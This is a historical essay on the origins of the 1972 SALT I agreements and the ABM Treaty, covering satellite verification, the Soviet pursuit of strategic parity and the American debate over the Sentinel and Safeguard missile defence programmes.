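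### What the 1972 agreements protected and counted

The ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement deal with verification in almost identical words. Under Article XII of the treaty (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) and Article V of the Interim Agreement (reprinted by the National Academies), each country checks compliance by its own national technical means. Neither country may interfere with the other's means or use "deliberate concealment measures" to impede them, but neither has to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. For instance, a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

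The ban on interference was somewhat urgent because the Soviet Union had tested anti-satellite weapons in October 1970. It also suited Moscow, whose negotiators indicated that December that they wanted to protect Soviet satellites. Neither article contains the word "satellite". Both require each country to use its technical means in line with "generally recognized principles of international law", and American agencies disagreed about whether to put on record that their current practices complied. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a statement agreed by both sides, while the State Department and the CIA wanted no formal statement.

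Negotiators mostly limited what satellites could photograph. A silo cannot move and a missile submarine is hard to hide while it is being fitted out, but a spare missile can be stored in a warehouse. Coe and Vaynman point out that the American freeze proposals of 1964 had concentrated on missiles, whereas SALT I limited silos and submarines, because satellites could reliably observe launchers but not missiles. Photographs also could not show how many warheads a missile carried.

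The big radars needed for missile defence were also easy to find. In an agreed statement that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the two governments limited phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. Apart from exceptions in the treaty, neither country could deploy one whose average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres exceeded three million. A radar of 10,000 watts with an antenna of 300 square metres would be exactly at the limit. The treaty exempted radars that served as national technical means, so the limit did not interfere with verification.

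The superpowers' choice of limits depended only partly on what satellites could see. Satellites could see bombers on airfields, yet the Interim Agreement left bombers out, while the ABM Treaty included some promises that photographs could not easily check. Some Americans worried that the Soviet Union would turn its SA-5 anti-aircraft missile into an ABM. In June 1970 a Soviet official told the Americans that this would mean replacing nearly every component, as the CIA had long believed, but some worry remained. In August 1972 Major General Lew Allen, of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the American satellites, warned that an ABM disguised as an anti-aircraft missile would be very hard to identify. Even silos could cause arguments. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists among alleged Soviet violations some "special-purpose"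 silos, which were launch control facilities.

### Satellites and the date of the agreements

The lack of satellites could have prevented an agreement for at most the first 180 of the 321 months between Hiroshima and the Moscow signing. For nearly all of those 180 months, neither government was proposing the kind of limit that satellites could later check. The American Corona satellites then flew for 111 months before the talks opened in November 1969.

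Corona satellites had been returning film for more than three years when Washington proposed a freeze in January 1964. Coe and Vaynman are therefore wrong to attribute the failure of that freeze and the success of SALT I to the launch of American spy satellites in between. In a study attached to a memorandum that same month, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote that satellites already gave the United States the "open skies" coverage Eisenhower had requested in 1955. The agency thought satellites could identify strategic weapons during testing, production and deployment, though it still wanted other ways of collecting information. The proposed freeze called for extensive inspection on the ground.

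A more defensible argument is that American officials needed several years to trust the satellites. An American paper of 1966, released by the National Reconnaissance Office, listed possible benefits of disclosing the satellites, including that they could meet the essential verification requirements of arms control agreements. The confident report on ICBM complexes followed in 1968. Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, said in 1972 that confidence in such estimates had allowed Nixon to enter the talks. He was opening a classified museum display about Corona, so he may have overstated the satellites' importance, but his claim is plausible.

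The time it took to trust satellites might explain some of the delay up to 1966 or 1968, but later events suggest that political interest in an agreement was growing faster than the technology to verify one. In the spring of 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled Hexagon, a new satellite meant to combine Corona's coverage with Gambit's detail, to save money. Intelligence officials got the program restored, partly by showing that the American proposals for SALT depended on it. The talks opened 19 months before the first Hexagon flew, and according to The Space Review, officers of the National Reconnaissance Office spent part of that time trying to temper the negotiators' optimism about what satellites could verify. If doubts about verification had been holding up the talks, the satellite experts would probably have been reassuring the diplomats instead.

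Moscow's objection that the 1964 freeze would leave it behind in numbers had nothing to do with inspectors. Coe and Vaynman concede the point in a footnote, but their theory has trouble explaining it. In their model, a state that agrees not to arm gets a better settlement of other disputes in return, and the freeze offered the Soviet Union no such compensation. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that one must ask why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce an agreement. An American offer in 1964 to rely on satellites alone would have removed the Soviet objection to inspectors but not to the numbers.

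## Strategic parity and the Soviet build-up

In 1964 the Soviet Union had far fewer strategic missiles than the United States, and it turned down an American offer to freeze both forces. By the summer of 1968 it had nearly caught up in ICBMs, and it agreed to talks. Many accounts of SALT therefore say that Moscow would not limit its forces until it reached parity. That is probably about half of the explanation. "Parity" can mean three things, which the Soviet Union achieved at different times, and the Soviet pursuit of parity does not explain why Washington accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union in 1972.

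### Three meanings of parity

If parity means equal numbers, the Soviet Union reached it in ICBMs in 1969. Two weeks before the talks opened that November, Time's *Arms Control* reported an American estimate of 1,350 Soviet ICBMs in place or in preparation, against 1,054 American ones. The Soviet Union drew level in about 1970 or 1971 if submarine missiles are included, and in about 1972 if bombers are also counted. It was still well behind in warheads when Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I.

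Parity can also mean an equal ability to retaliate, in other words mutual vulnerability. *SALT II*, from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, uses the word in this sense. A country with 200 missiles that are sure to survive an attack has this ability even if its rival has 1,000.

American officials came to believe in this kind of parity between about 1962 and 1967. In July 1961, according to The American Prospect (1994), some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently thought the United States would have a large enough missile lead for a successful first strike in late 1963. But in November 1962, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, agreed that a full first-strike capability was not feasible in the mid-1960s. The historian James Cameron writes in *What History Can Teach* (2020) that Kennedy had realised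 by August 1963 that a first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. McNamara said much the same publicly in September 1967. Soviet planners may have felt secure rather later, because they had the smaller force and had to allow for a surprise attack.

The third meaning is recognised equal status. In the autumn of 1968 the two governments exchanged draft principles for the talks, and Moscow asked for a statement that "equal security should be assured for both sides". The Pentagon wanted to delete "equal", which it thought might imply equal numbers of weapons. Other American officials pointed out that Washington had already accepted the idea of equality in a joint statement of 1961, so they changed the wording to "security should be assured equally for both sides". This account comes from the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's classified history of the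 Johnson years. Moscow received fuller recognition on 29 May 1972, three days after SALT I, when Nixon and Brezhnev signed a statement that based their countries' relations on equality.

### The forces from 1962 to 1972

The figures in the table below are rounded from Western estimates and leave out unfinished launchers and medium-range bombers. Estimates for the same year can differ by 100 missiles or more, depending on the month and on whether analysts counted unfinished silos.

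| | ICBMs: US | ICBMs: USSR | SLBMs: US | SLBMs: USSR | Long-range bombers: US | Long-range bombers: USSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 200–300 | under 100 | about 150 | under 100 | about 600 | under 200 |
| 1964 | about 800 | about 200 | about 400 | about 100 | about 600 | under 200 |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 500–700 | 656 | about 100 | about 600 | about 150 |
| Mid-1968 | 1,054 | about 850 | 656 | about 100 | about 600 | about 150 |
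| 1969 | 1,054 | about 1,050 | 656 | about 200 | about 550 | about 150 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,530 | 656 | about 500 | about 450 | about 140 |

In late 1972, American officials preparing for the next round of talks put the American force at 2,200 missiles and bombers and the Soviet force at 2,500. These figures included launchers under construction, as under the Interim Agreement.

The United States kept its lead in warheads throughout. McNamara said in his 1967 speech that the United States could reliably deliver at least three or four times as many as the Soviet Union. By 1972 the ratio was a little over two to one, but the numerical gap was growing as MIRVs entered service.

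The Soviet Union quadrupled its ICBM force between 1964 and 1968 and then nearly doubled it by 1972. The OSD Historical Office attributes this build-up to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States, which had much stronger forces, compelled Moscow to withdraw its missiles from Cuba.

Moscow could catch up only because Washington stopped building ICBMs. American officials were inclined to stop even before they proposed a freeze. In December 1963 Johnson's budget director, Kermit Gordon, questioned the need for Minuteman missiles beyond the 950 already approved (*Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*). He wanted to save $571 million in new spending authority in the next budget. The United States eventually built 1,000 Minutemen, which, with 54 older Titans, gave it 1,054 ICBMs.

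### The freeze offer of January 1964

The closest thing to a test of the parity explanation began on 21 January 1964, six weeks after Gordon's memorandum. Johnson's *Statement by the President on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference* (1964) proposed that the two sides "explore freezing the numbers and kinds of their strategic nuclear vehicles", meaning both offensive and defensive planes and missiles. The United States then had about four ICBMs for every Soviet one and about the same advantage in submarine missiles.

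The offer grew out of a more ambitious plan. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had wanted to propose cutting nuclear delivery vehicles by 30 percent without waiting for cuts in conventional forces. Other parts of the government would not agree, and the freeze came out of that dispute. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, written to McNamara in January, listed the freeze fifteenth among sixteen possible proposals. Somebody wrote "emphasis" beside it by hand and "No" beside the sixteenth, a halt to all arms production. McGeorge Bundy wrote that he wanted the United States to appear ready to begin in any of a dozen or more ways.

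The government had not worked out the details when Johnson spoke. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Actions* shows that in June senior officials were still undecided about which controls to put on launchers, how far to limit research and test models, what counted as an ABM system and whether spot inspections needed aircraft. They expected the negotiations to take three or four years. In August the American delegate in Geneva presented a verification plan, but it did not include the number of inspections Washington wanted.

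Soviet diplomats complained at first that a freeze would still let NATO create its planned "multilateral force", a fleet of missile ships with crews from several countries. They feared the fleet would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. They also asked why the offer left out shorter-range missiles. After August they objected to the inspections. Their delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, hinted privately that something might be possible if Washington dropped the inspections, but he made no proposal of his own.

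The Soviet complaints on record in 1964 were mostly about Germany and inspectors, but the American agency concluded in its history that Moscow would not accept measures that preserved American superiority. Later evidence supports this conclusion. Early in 1967, when Washington was no longer asking for inspectors, Gromyko accused it of using "stability" as an excuse to preserve the existing strategic situation.

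The American documents also show that officials saw the advantage of negotiating while ahead. In 1964 the Joint Chiefs agreed with the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that cutting both forces by 30 percent would benefit the United States. Such a cut would reduce forces of 1,000 and 250 missiles, for example, to 700 and 175, which is still four to one. The agency realised that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept this method, because it would first have to declare how few weapons it had. In 1965 the agency suggested instead that each side remove about 700 launchers and aircraft over three years, with no declarations. The Joint Chiefs objected that Moscow could make up its 700 from short-range and obsolete weapons, while the United States would have to destroy half of its Minuteman force. The proposal went no further.

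Moscow's own plan of 1964 would have produced equality at once. Under Gromyko's "nuclear umbrella", each country would have kept a small missile force while it disarmed, probably fewer than 100 missiles. Washington rejected the plan partly because it would have ended American superiority at the start and would also have abolished foreign bases. Each government therefore turned down a limit that year that would have left its rival better off than it was prepared to accept.

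### What had changed by June 1968

On 27 June 1968 Gromyko told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that his government was ready to discuss limits on strategic weapons. By then the Soviet Union had about 80 percent as many ICBMs as the United States, up from 25 percent in 1964, and many more under construction. This would be strong evidence for the parity explanation if the force ratio were the only thing that had changed since 1964.

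There were at least three other differences. Washington had dropped its demand for inspectors, at least as a condition for starting talks. The multilateral force had been abandoned. And Moscow was agreeing to much less. In 1964 Washington had asked it to consider a freeze, but in his letter of May 1968 Johnson asked only for a date to begin talks and deliberately proposed no plan. Agreeing to talks did not require the Soviet Union to stop building missiles, and it kept building them for almost four years.

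By 1967 the United States was offering to verify an agreement by satellite and had abandoned the multilateral force, but Moscow still would not set a date for talks. The Soviet Union then had roughly half as many ICBMs as the United States. This suggests that its lag in missiles mattered more than inspection or West German access to nuclear weapons, although the Vietnam War and Soviet doubts about limiting missile defences could also explain the hesitation.

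### The parity argument, step by step

The argument depends on five claims, some much better supported than others.

1. A freeze preserves whatever gap exists when it starts. This is true by definition, though governments can bargain over whether to count unfinished silos as part of the force.
2. Soviet leaders thought a permanent gap was worse than an arms race. Gromyko's complaint of 1967 and the cost of the build-up both point this way. Fear of an American first strike may explain their attitude in 1964, but it explains less by 1968, when American officials were sure that the Soviet Union could retaliate. Prestige probably mattered more by then.
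3. They expected to close the gap by waiting. This was a gamble in 1964, when American factories were turning out missiles quickly, and a safe assumption once the United States had stopped at 1,054.
4. American leaders would not offer equality any sooner. Washington refused equal small forces in 1964, and the Joint Chiefs still insisted in the spring of 1968 that any agreement must preserve an overall American lead in numbers.
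5. When the forces were roughly equal, both governments preferred a freeze to more building. The evidence for this is weak. The Soviet Union was already ahead in ICBMs when it proposed an agreement on ABMs alone in December 1970.

Parity can explain why Moscow would not accept a freeze in 1964, but not why it accepted one in 1972. By then the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in ICBMs, and the United States was not building any more, so Moscow had no obvious reason to stop. It probably agreed because it received a limit on American missile defences in exchange.

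### Did Washington expect Moscow to stay behind?

Cameron puts more of the blame on the American side. In his chapter *First Steps toward SALT, 1966–1969*, he argues that Johnson and McNamara were too confident that the Soviet Union would concede nuclear superiority, because they thought its economy could not bear an arms race. He compares this with their belief that bombing would bring North Vietnam to terms. In both cases they assumed that a communist government would put living standards ahead of its other goals. When Moscow refused to give way, the administration was unwilling to accept talks based on parity because it feared political damage at home.

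This fits much of what American officials did in 1967. That September the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency tried and failed to remove the word "superiority" from McNamara's speech on missile defence. McNamara had already questioned in March whether anyone could define superiority meaningfully, when General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping it. The Pentagon's Joint History Office lists the subject among the many on which McNamara and the Chiefs disagreed. It was easier for him to keep using the word in public than to settle the argument.

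In September 1967, Foy Kohler of the State Department went further, drafting an offer to reduce American ICBMs from 1,054 to the Soviet total if Moscow cut its submarine and medium-range missiles to the American figure of 656. His superiors took no formal action on the paper.

Cameron's account fits less well by the summer of 1968. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Clifford to President Johnson*, dated 29 July, judged American forces "more than adequate" by the standard of assured destruction. In August Johnson approved, for planning purposes, a negotiating position that would have frozen both sides' land-based launchers and missile submarines and allowed them equal numbers of ABM launchers. Johnson was not proposing full parity, since an immediate freeze would still have left the United States ahead in submarine missiles and bombers, but he was ready to accept near-equality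 in ICBMs, which he had not been ready to offer in 1964.

Cameron's explanation and the parity argument are compatible. If Moscow would not settle for less than equality and Washington expected it to, no agreement was possible until either the numbers or the expectations changed. Cameron shows that the delay was partly a mistake. If Johnson had understood in 1966 that the Soviet Union would spend whatever equality required, he might have offered it while Moscow still had only a few hundred ICBMs, though Moscow might not have believed the offer.

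### A deal made on a worsening trend

Another explanation is that the United States settled in 1972 because the Soviet Union was still building launchers and Congress would not pay to keep pace, so each year of waiting would have produced a freeze less favorable to the United States. This would explain why the United States accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union, whereas one would expect equal limits if parity had made the agreement possible.

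From 1969 to 1972 the Soviet ICBM force grew by about 160 missiles a year while the American force did not grow at all. Two more years at that rate would have added some 320 missiles to the Soviet lead. An American president who expected no money for new missiles therefore had good reason to accept an unequal freeze, and it made little difference whether the two forces had ever been exactly equal.

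Nixon wrote to Kissinger that the Soviets had "closed the gap" and were still increasing their forces, and that the gap must not widen in their favour. He hoped that an American ABM programme would give him something to trade. But in August 1969 the Senate approved its funding by a single vote, which showed how hard it would be to get money for new nuclear weapons. Cameron concludes that Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts about SALT I but considered it the best deal available.

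John Maurer, another historian, whose work Cameron draws on, sees more calculation in it. Maurer argues that Nixon used SALT to cap Soviet missile numbers and calm public hostility to nuclear weapons, while moving the competition into technology, where the United States was strong. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird insisted on technological improvements, and the administration pressed on with MIRVs, the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber. If Maurer is right, the unequal launcher limits were less of a concession than they look, because Nixon was giving up a race in missile numbers that he could not afford in return for a technological race that he expected to win.

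There is good evidence that Congress played a part under Nixon. When officials discussed equal limits for the next agreement in late 1972, the easiest figure to negotiate was the Soviet level of 2,500, but Kissinger was not sure that Congress would pay for the 300 extra American missiles or bombers needed to reach it. Earlier, in 1965, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had warned that a continuing arms race would put the United States at a disadvantage within a few years. The CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission doubted this, and the government did not change its offer. Washington apparently moved only after the American position had actually declined and the Senate had nearly voted down the response.

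### From superiority to sufficiency

During the 1968 election campaign, Nixon promised to restore clear American military superiority. At a press conference on 27 January 1969, a week after taking office, he said he preferred the word "sufficiency" to "superiority" or "parity".

In June his administration defined the word by four tests. American forces had to be able to retaliate strongly enough to deter a surprise attack, and they had to give the Soviet Union no incentive to strike first in a crisis. They also had to keep the Soviet Union from being able to do considerably more damage to the United States than it would suffer itself. Finally, the United States had to have some defence against small or accidental attacks. None of these tests required it to match the Soviet Union's number of missiles, so the president could sign an agreement that allowed Moscow more launchers without admitting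 that the United States had fallen behind.

Nixon's policy differed less from McNamara's than the new term suggested. McNamara had also planned American forces around the ability to retaliate, although he continued to claim superiority. Nixon's test of relative damage was more demanding than McNamara's assured destruction because it compared what each country would lose. Nixon also still worried about how the balance looked, and told the National Security Council, "To our allies and the public, appearances matter." Seymour Weiss, a State Department official, pointed out that the United States had told its allies it was ahead in quality and could not now say that this made no difference.

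According to the official Pentagon history, Nixon entered the talks because parity had arrived. But it defines parity as the ability of both sides to retaliate, and American officials had been saying for years that the Soviet Union could do that. That kind of parity cannot explain why the talks began in 1969 rather than, say, 1966. By 1969, the Soviet Union had more missiles, and the United States had a president who was willing to stop promising superiority.

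### How to tell the explanations apart

Three versions of the argument remain, each with different implications. Moscow may have waited until it had reached parity, or only until it was sure it would. Alternatively, the decisive change may have come in Washington, which accepted limits because its position was getting worse.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Parity reached | Moscow refuses to talk while it is behind | It agreed to talk when it had about 200 fewer ICBMs and over 500 fewer submarine missiles |
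| Parity expected | Moscow talks once it is sure to catch up before any limit takes effect | It agreed in 1968, had drawn level in missiles by about 1971 and signed in 1972 |
| Worsening trend | Washington accepts a Soviet lead to stop it from growing | It accepted a lead of over a third in missile launchers |

The dates are consistent with Moscow waiting until it was confident of catching up, but count against the idea that it waited until it had reached parity. Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet specialist on the United States, told Westerners in 1969 that there was no longer a significant strategic gap and that this would make it easier to limit arms. But his remarks were meant for a foreign audience and came after Moscow had already agreed to talk. A Soviet planning paper from early 1968 would be better evidence. If it recommended talks because silos already under construction would bring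 parity before an agreement could be signed, the case that expected parity led Moscow to negotiate would be strong. If it focused mainly on American missile defences or the cost of the build-up, parity would seem more incidental to the decision.

The worsening trend best explains why Washington accepted the terms it did. American documents showing that Nixon turned down equal limits that Moscow was willing to sign would cast serious doubt on this explanation. The trend explains little about Soviet motives and, if anything, makes them harder to understand, because a government gaining about 160 ICBMs a year had good reason to let the talks drag on.

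## The American debate over missile defence

Unequal forces help explain why Moscow refused a freeze in 1964, but missile defence made an agreement urgent for Washington. By late 1966 the Soviet Union had begun building an ABM system around Moscow, American engineers had one almost ready to build, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to start work. That December McNamara recommended negotiating limits on ABM deployment (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*). He already expected the race between defences and missiles that he would describe in San Francisco. In March 1967 Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, told the allies that Washington had to decide whether to deploy and wanted to sound out Moscow first (*Statement by Ambassador Cleveland at Special Meeting of the Council*).

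### From Nike-Zeus to Safeguard

The Pentagon planned four systems between 1955 and 1969. The last three used much the same equipment for different purposes.

| System | What it would protect | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Nike-Zeus (begun 1955) | 35 separate areas | Soviet Union |
| Nike-X (begun 1961–62) | 25 or 50 large cities, with thinner cover elsewhere | Soviet Union |
| Sentinel (announced 1967) | Cities across the country, and some missile silos | China, and accidental launches |
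| Safeguard (announced 1969) | Minuteman silos first, wider areas later | Soviet Union, then China and accidental launches |

Nike-Zeus had a slow interceptor, and its radars turned mechanically and could follow only a few targets at once. In 1959 the Army asked for 120 batteries at a cost of $13–14 billion. Eisenhower wanted more tests first, and all but one of the Joint Chiefs agreed. McNamara later wrote that the Army would have had to tear out most of the system almost before it worked.

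Nike-X replaced the rotating radars with phased arrays and added Sprint, a missile that could climb 80,000 feet in ten seconds. But a Sprint battery could defend only the area within about 25 miles. An attacker could explode warheads on the ground outside that area and let the wind carry the fallout into the defended city. In 1965 the Pentagon therefore began work on Spartan, a missile with a range of over 400 nautical miles that would destroy warheads in space with X-rays from its own nuclear explosion. About a dozen Spartan batteries could give the whole country some protection.

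Sentinel was a small version of Nike-X. It would have had 480 Spartan and 192 Sprint interceptors, whereas the heavier Nike-X plan called for 8,500, according to the U.S. Army's *Today in Space and Missile Defense History*. On 14 March 1969, Nixon announced that he would substantially modify Sentinel (White House, *Press Conference No. 4 of the President of the United States*, 1969). He wanted a system of twelve sites, soon known as Safeguard, starting at the Minuteman fields. Burr (2000), in *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago*, considers Safeguard's missions essentially the same as Sentinel's, though Nixon had changed their order.

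### Decoys, blackout and saturation

A missile can release metal balloons, dummy warheads and strips of foil along with its real warhead. Spartan had to work in space, where there is no air to slow the lighter objects, so they all travel together and a radar may be unable to tell them apart. According to Time's *The ABM*, the physicist and Nobel laureate Hans Bethe told a Senate subcommittee in March 1969 that the hardware was well designed and that he could accept Sprints around missile silos. But he had doubts about Spartan. Supporters of Sentinel assumed China's first missiles would be too crude to carry decoys, but Bethe expected the Chinese to design their missiles with the American defence in mind.

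Radar blackout was harder to assess. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere creates a region that radar cannot penetrate, and the defenders' own warheads could cause one as easily as the attacker's. Higher radar frequencies reduce the effect but make long-range radars more expensive. McNamara admitted that nobody knew how many explosions the Soviet Union would need to black out the system's radars. The United States had carried out few tests at the relevant heights, and the 1963 test ban ruled out any more.

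Even a defence with perfect detection would eventually run out of interceptors. McNamara said in San Francisco that an enemy could defeat any feasible system by sending more warheads or dummies than it had interceptors to stop them. The Pentagon planned about 100 test shots in the Pacific between 1969 and 1972, but it could rehearse a mass attack only in computer simulations, and programmers would have to foresee every eventuality.

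Supporters of missile defence had some good replies. Sprint was designed to intercept warheads after the air had separated them from the lighter decoys, which partly answered the first objection. A defence of silos also does not have to be nearly perfect. If it saves 50 missiles out of 150, those 50 can retaliate, whereas a city is destroyed even if nine warheads out of ten are stopped. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a private research centre, argued that even a flawed defence makes an attack harder to plan and so less likely. General Wheeler of the Joint Chiefs similarly argued that Soviet leaders would be less sure of the result of a first strike. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1966), which advised the Pentagon, thought that money spent on an ABM system might buy substantially more deterrence than further major improvements to offensive missiles.

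### What it costs to cancel one warhead

Much of the debate was about whether adding a warhead cost less than stopping one. Suppose a single-warhead missile and its silo cost $10 million, a decoy costs $500,000, and an interceptor with its share of the radars costs $4 million. (McNamara's light system of 1966 works out at about $4.4 million per interceptor.) Suppose also that the defenders fire three interceptors at each object, as the Army had planned to do with Nike-Zeus.

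| The attacker adds | Attacker's cost | The defender must add | Defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile without decoys | $10 million | 3 interceptors | $12 million |
| One missile with four convincing decoys | $12 million | 15 interceptors | $60 million |
| One missile that could hit any of 25 cities, each with its own short-range defence | $10 million | 75 interceptors | $300 million |
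| One missile with four decoys that the radars recognise, against interceptors reliable enough to fire singly | $12 million | 1 interceptor | $4 million |

In the second case, a defender who spends $12 billion can offset 200 missiles, but the attacker can replace them for $2.4 billion. The defender has bought no protection, and both countries have more weapons. In the last case, the attacker runs out of money first. Brennan thought technology had reached the point where offence and defence needed equal effort. Simon Ramo, a former chief scientist of the Air Force's ICBM programme, replied that he could wreck the system with a tenth of its budget.

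A much richer country might still be able to afford a missile defence that cost more than the missiles needed to overcome it, which is one reason why a thin defence against China looked more sensible than a thick one against the Soviet Union.

McNamara's secret estimates of 1966 were less one-sided than the argument he became known for. They compared the cost of an American ABM system with the cost of enough new mobile Soviet ICBMs to offset it. How the two costs compared depended on how many Americans Soviet leaders thought they had to be able to kill in retaliation to deter an attack.

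| American deaths that Moscow considers enough to deter | Soviet spending needed per American dollar |
|---|---|
| 22 million | $0.25 |
| 33 million | $0.50 |
| 44 million | $1.00 |
| 55 million | $1.25 |
| 66 million | $1.67 |

So the Soviet Union had the cheaper task only if its leaders would settle for being able to kill fewer than 44 million people. McNamara based his conclusion on his belief that Moscow could afford to respond and would do so at almost any cost, just as the United States would. It did not really depend on the ratio.

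He also estimated how many Americans would die if the Soviet Union struck first in 1976. The listed prices are for construction, and he thought the actual costs would be 50 to 100 percent higher.

| | No ABM system | 25 cities, $9.9 billion | 50 cities, $19.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow does not respond | 100 million | 15 million | 10 million |
| Moscow adds 200 missiles (25 cities) or 650 (50 cities) | | 90 million | 75 million |

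McNamara wrote that, once the Soviets responded, missile defences would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense". That understates the importance of saving 25 million lives. His better argument was that the figures assumed the defences would work well, which nobody could promise.

In his San Francisco speech of September 1967, McNamara put the price of a heavy system at $40 billion, according to Gwertzman (1967), *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*. He had used the same figure in the 1966 memorandum, where he explained that Tampa, Birmingham and Sacramento would object to paying taxes to protect New York and Washington, and that such pressures would keep the system growing. In public, though, he said that money was not the issue, because the two countries could each spend $4 billion or $40 billion and be no more secure. That month, *Time* reported that supporters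 of a heavy defence expected it to reduce American deaths in a surprise attack from at least 120 million to 30 million. McNamara replied that the Soviet Union would build more warheads until the figure was 120 million again.

### Why McNamara announced Sentinel

McNamara spent most of the speech explaining why a missile defence would be futile against the Soviet Union, then announced that the United States would build one against China. He said there were "marginal grounds" for it, and opponents quoted him for years.

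McNamara's positions on missile defence were less contradictory than they seem. He consistently opposed a heavy system and, according to the Office of the Historian, told Johnson that it was wrong even if Congress might "crucify" him for saying so. But he had already recommended a light system in the draft of December 1966, which he thought could limit American deaths from 75 Chinese missiles to about one million instead of ten million. He saw no need to rush, since he did not expect China to have a significant number of ICBMs before the mid-1970s.

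The administration hurried for political reasons. According to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966), the ABM was one of five major issues still dividing McNamara from the Joint Chiefs when they met Johnson in Texas. Congress had put about $168 million that the administration had not requested into the 1967 budget to prepare for production. At Glassboro in June 1967, Kosygin showed no interest in McNamara's case. Johnson faced an election the following year, and some in Washington joked that Sentinel was a defence against the Republicans. Rostow (1967) reported in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that McNamara had a first draft of the speech by 2 August.

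Aiming the system at China also let McNamara give the Joint Chiefs something they might later expand, without openly challenging Moscow. He warned in the speech of strong pressure to expand the system. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, predicted that the thin system would "be thick before long".

### The suburbs and the Senate

The first organised resistance came from people who lived near the planned missile sites. In the summer of 1968 a pile driver woke residents of Lynnfield, a Boston suburb, who then learned that the Army was planning to put nuclear-armed missiles there, Time reported. Representative Sidney Yates of Illinois told a congressional hearing about protests in Chicago, Detroit, Seattle and Los Angeles. One slogan was "No bombs in the backyard!", according to Time's *Shelving the Safeguard*.

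The Army's choice of sites made the critics' suspicions more plausible. Spartan could intercept a warhead hundreds of miles away and did not need to be in a suburb, but Sprint had to be close to whatever it defended. Sites near cities would therefore be useful if the government later wanted a heavy defence. In February 1969 Laird stopped work at Reading, another Boston suburb, pending a review. Nixon's decision to start with missile fields in Montana and North Dakota moved the first sites away from the suburbs, but six days later the Federation of American Scientists' *New FAS Statement Opposing ABM* (1969) also opposed the modified plan.

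Scientists had been advising against deployment in private since at least 1965. That October, according to Burr, a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee warned that an ABM system would encourage Moscow to build more missiles and better decoys, and might make allies think the United States was abandoning them. In 1969 former White House science advisers opposed Safeguard publicly. Senators who wanted to vote against a weapon that the Pentagon considered necessary could now cite people who had helped evaluate such weapons for the government.

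The effect on the Senate was considerable. Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469* shows that in June 1968 only 34 senators voted to delay ABM spending by a year, while 52 voted against. A year later the Armed Services Committee approved Safeguard by 10 votes to 7. The dissenters planned to file a minority report, which few observers could remember happening before on a major defence system. In the University of Toronto's *Senate Vote on ABM Deployment*, the Canadian ambassador predicted a final vote of perhaps 51 to 49.

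On 6 August 1969 the Senate voted three times on Safeguard. Margaret Chase Smith, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, first proposed to ban all spending on it, including research, and lost by 11 votes to 89. Other opponents then persuaded her to add a clause protecting research on other ABM systems. This version tied at 50–50, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 54*, and Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against it. An amendment fails on a tie, so Safeguard would have survived without his vote, although it became famous. The third proposal, from John Sherman Cooper, a Republican, and Philip Hart, a Democrat, would have allowed research on Safeguard but forbidden deployment. It lost by 49 to 51, Voteview records, as the ambassador had predicted. It received one vote fewer than Smith's second version, probably because Smith did not want to pay for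 any work on Safeguard.

### Did Safeguard bring Moscow to terms?

Nixon and Kissinger told Congress that they needed Safeguard as a bargaining chip to trade for limits on Soviet missiles. After visiting the North Dakota site in September 1972, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kenneth Rush called the system a "catalyst" for the agreement, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. Critics could answer that Congress had pushed Nixon into a treaty he had not wanted.

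Nixon certainly had not wanted an ABM treaty as strict as the one signed in 1972. In May 1969 Kissinger advised him that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest", because it would make Soviet retaliation after an American first strike more effective. In April 1970 the United States proposed, among other options, that each country defend only its capital. The National Security Archive suggests that the White House expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have strengthened its case to Congress for more ABM sites. Instead the Soviet delegation showed interest. Laird worried that Congress would find out and see even less reason to pay for Safeguard.

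Safeguard was meanwhile losing its military rationale. Bell Laboratories, the chief contractor, told the White House in April 1970 that it had deep misgivings, partly about decoys. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's aides reported that four Safeguard sites would save only about ten Minuteman missiles against the worst threat estimated for 1979. They still wanted to continue the programme as a bargaining chip. They also thought Congress was "highly unlikely" to fund area defence and might cancel Safeguard.

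Nixon then tried to make the American proposal match his budget requests. In March 1971 his delegation asked for four sites around American missile fields in exchange for one around Moscow. Soviet negotiators found this absurd, and over the summer the American demand fell to three sites and then two. That August Kissinger told Harold Brown, a member of the delegation, that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He kept them in the proposal because the administration had asked Congress for them and because they put pressure on Moscow.

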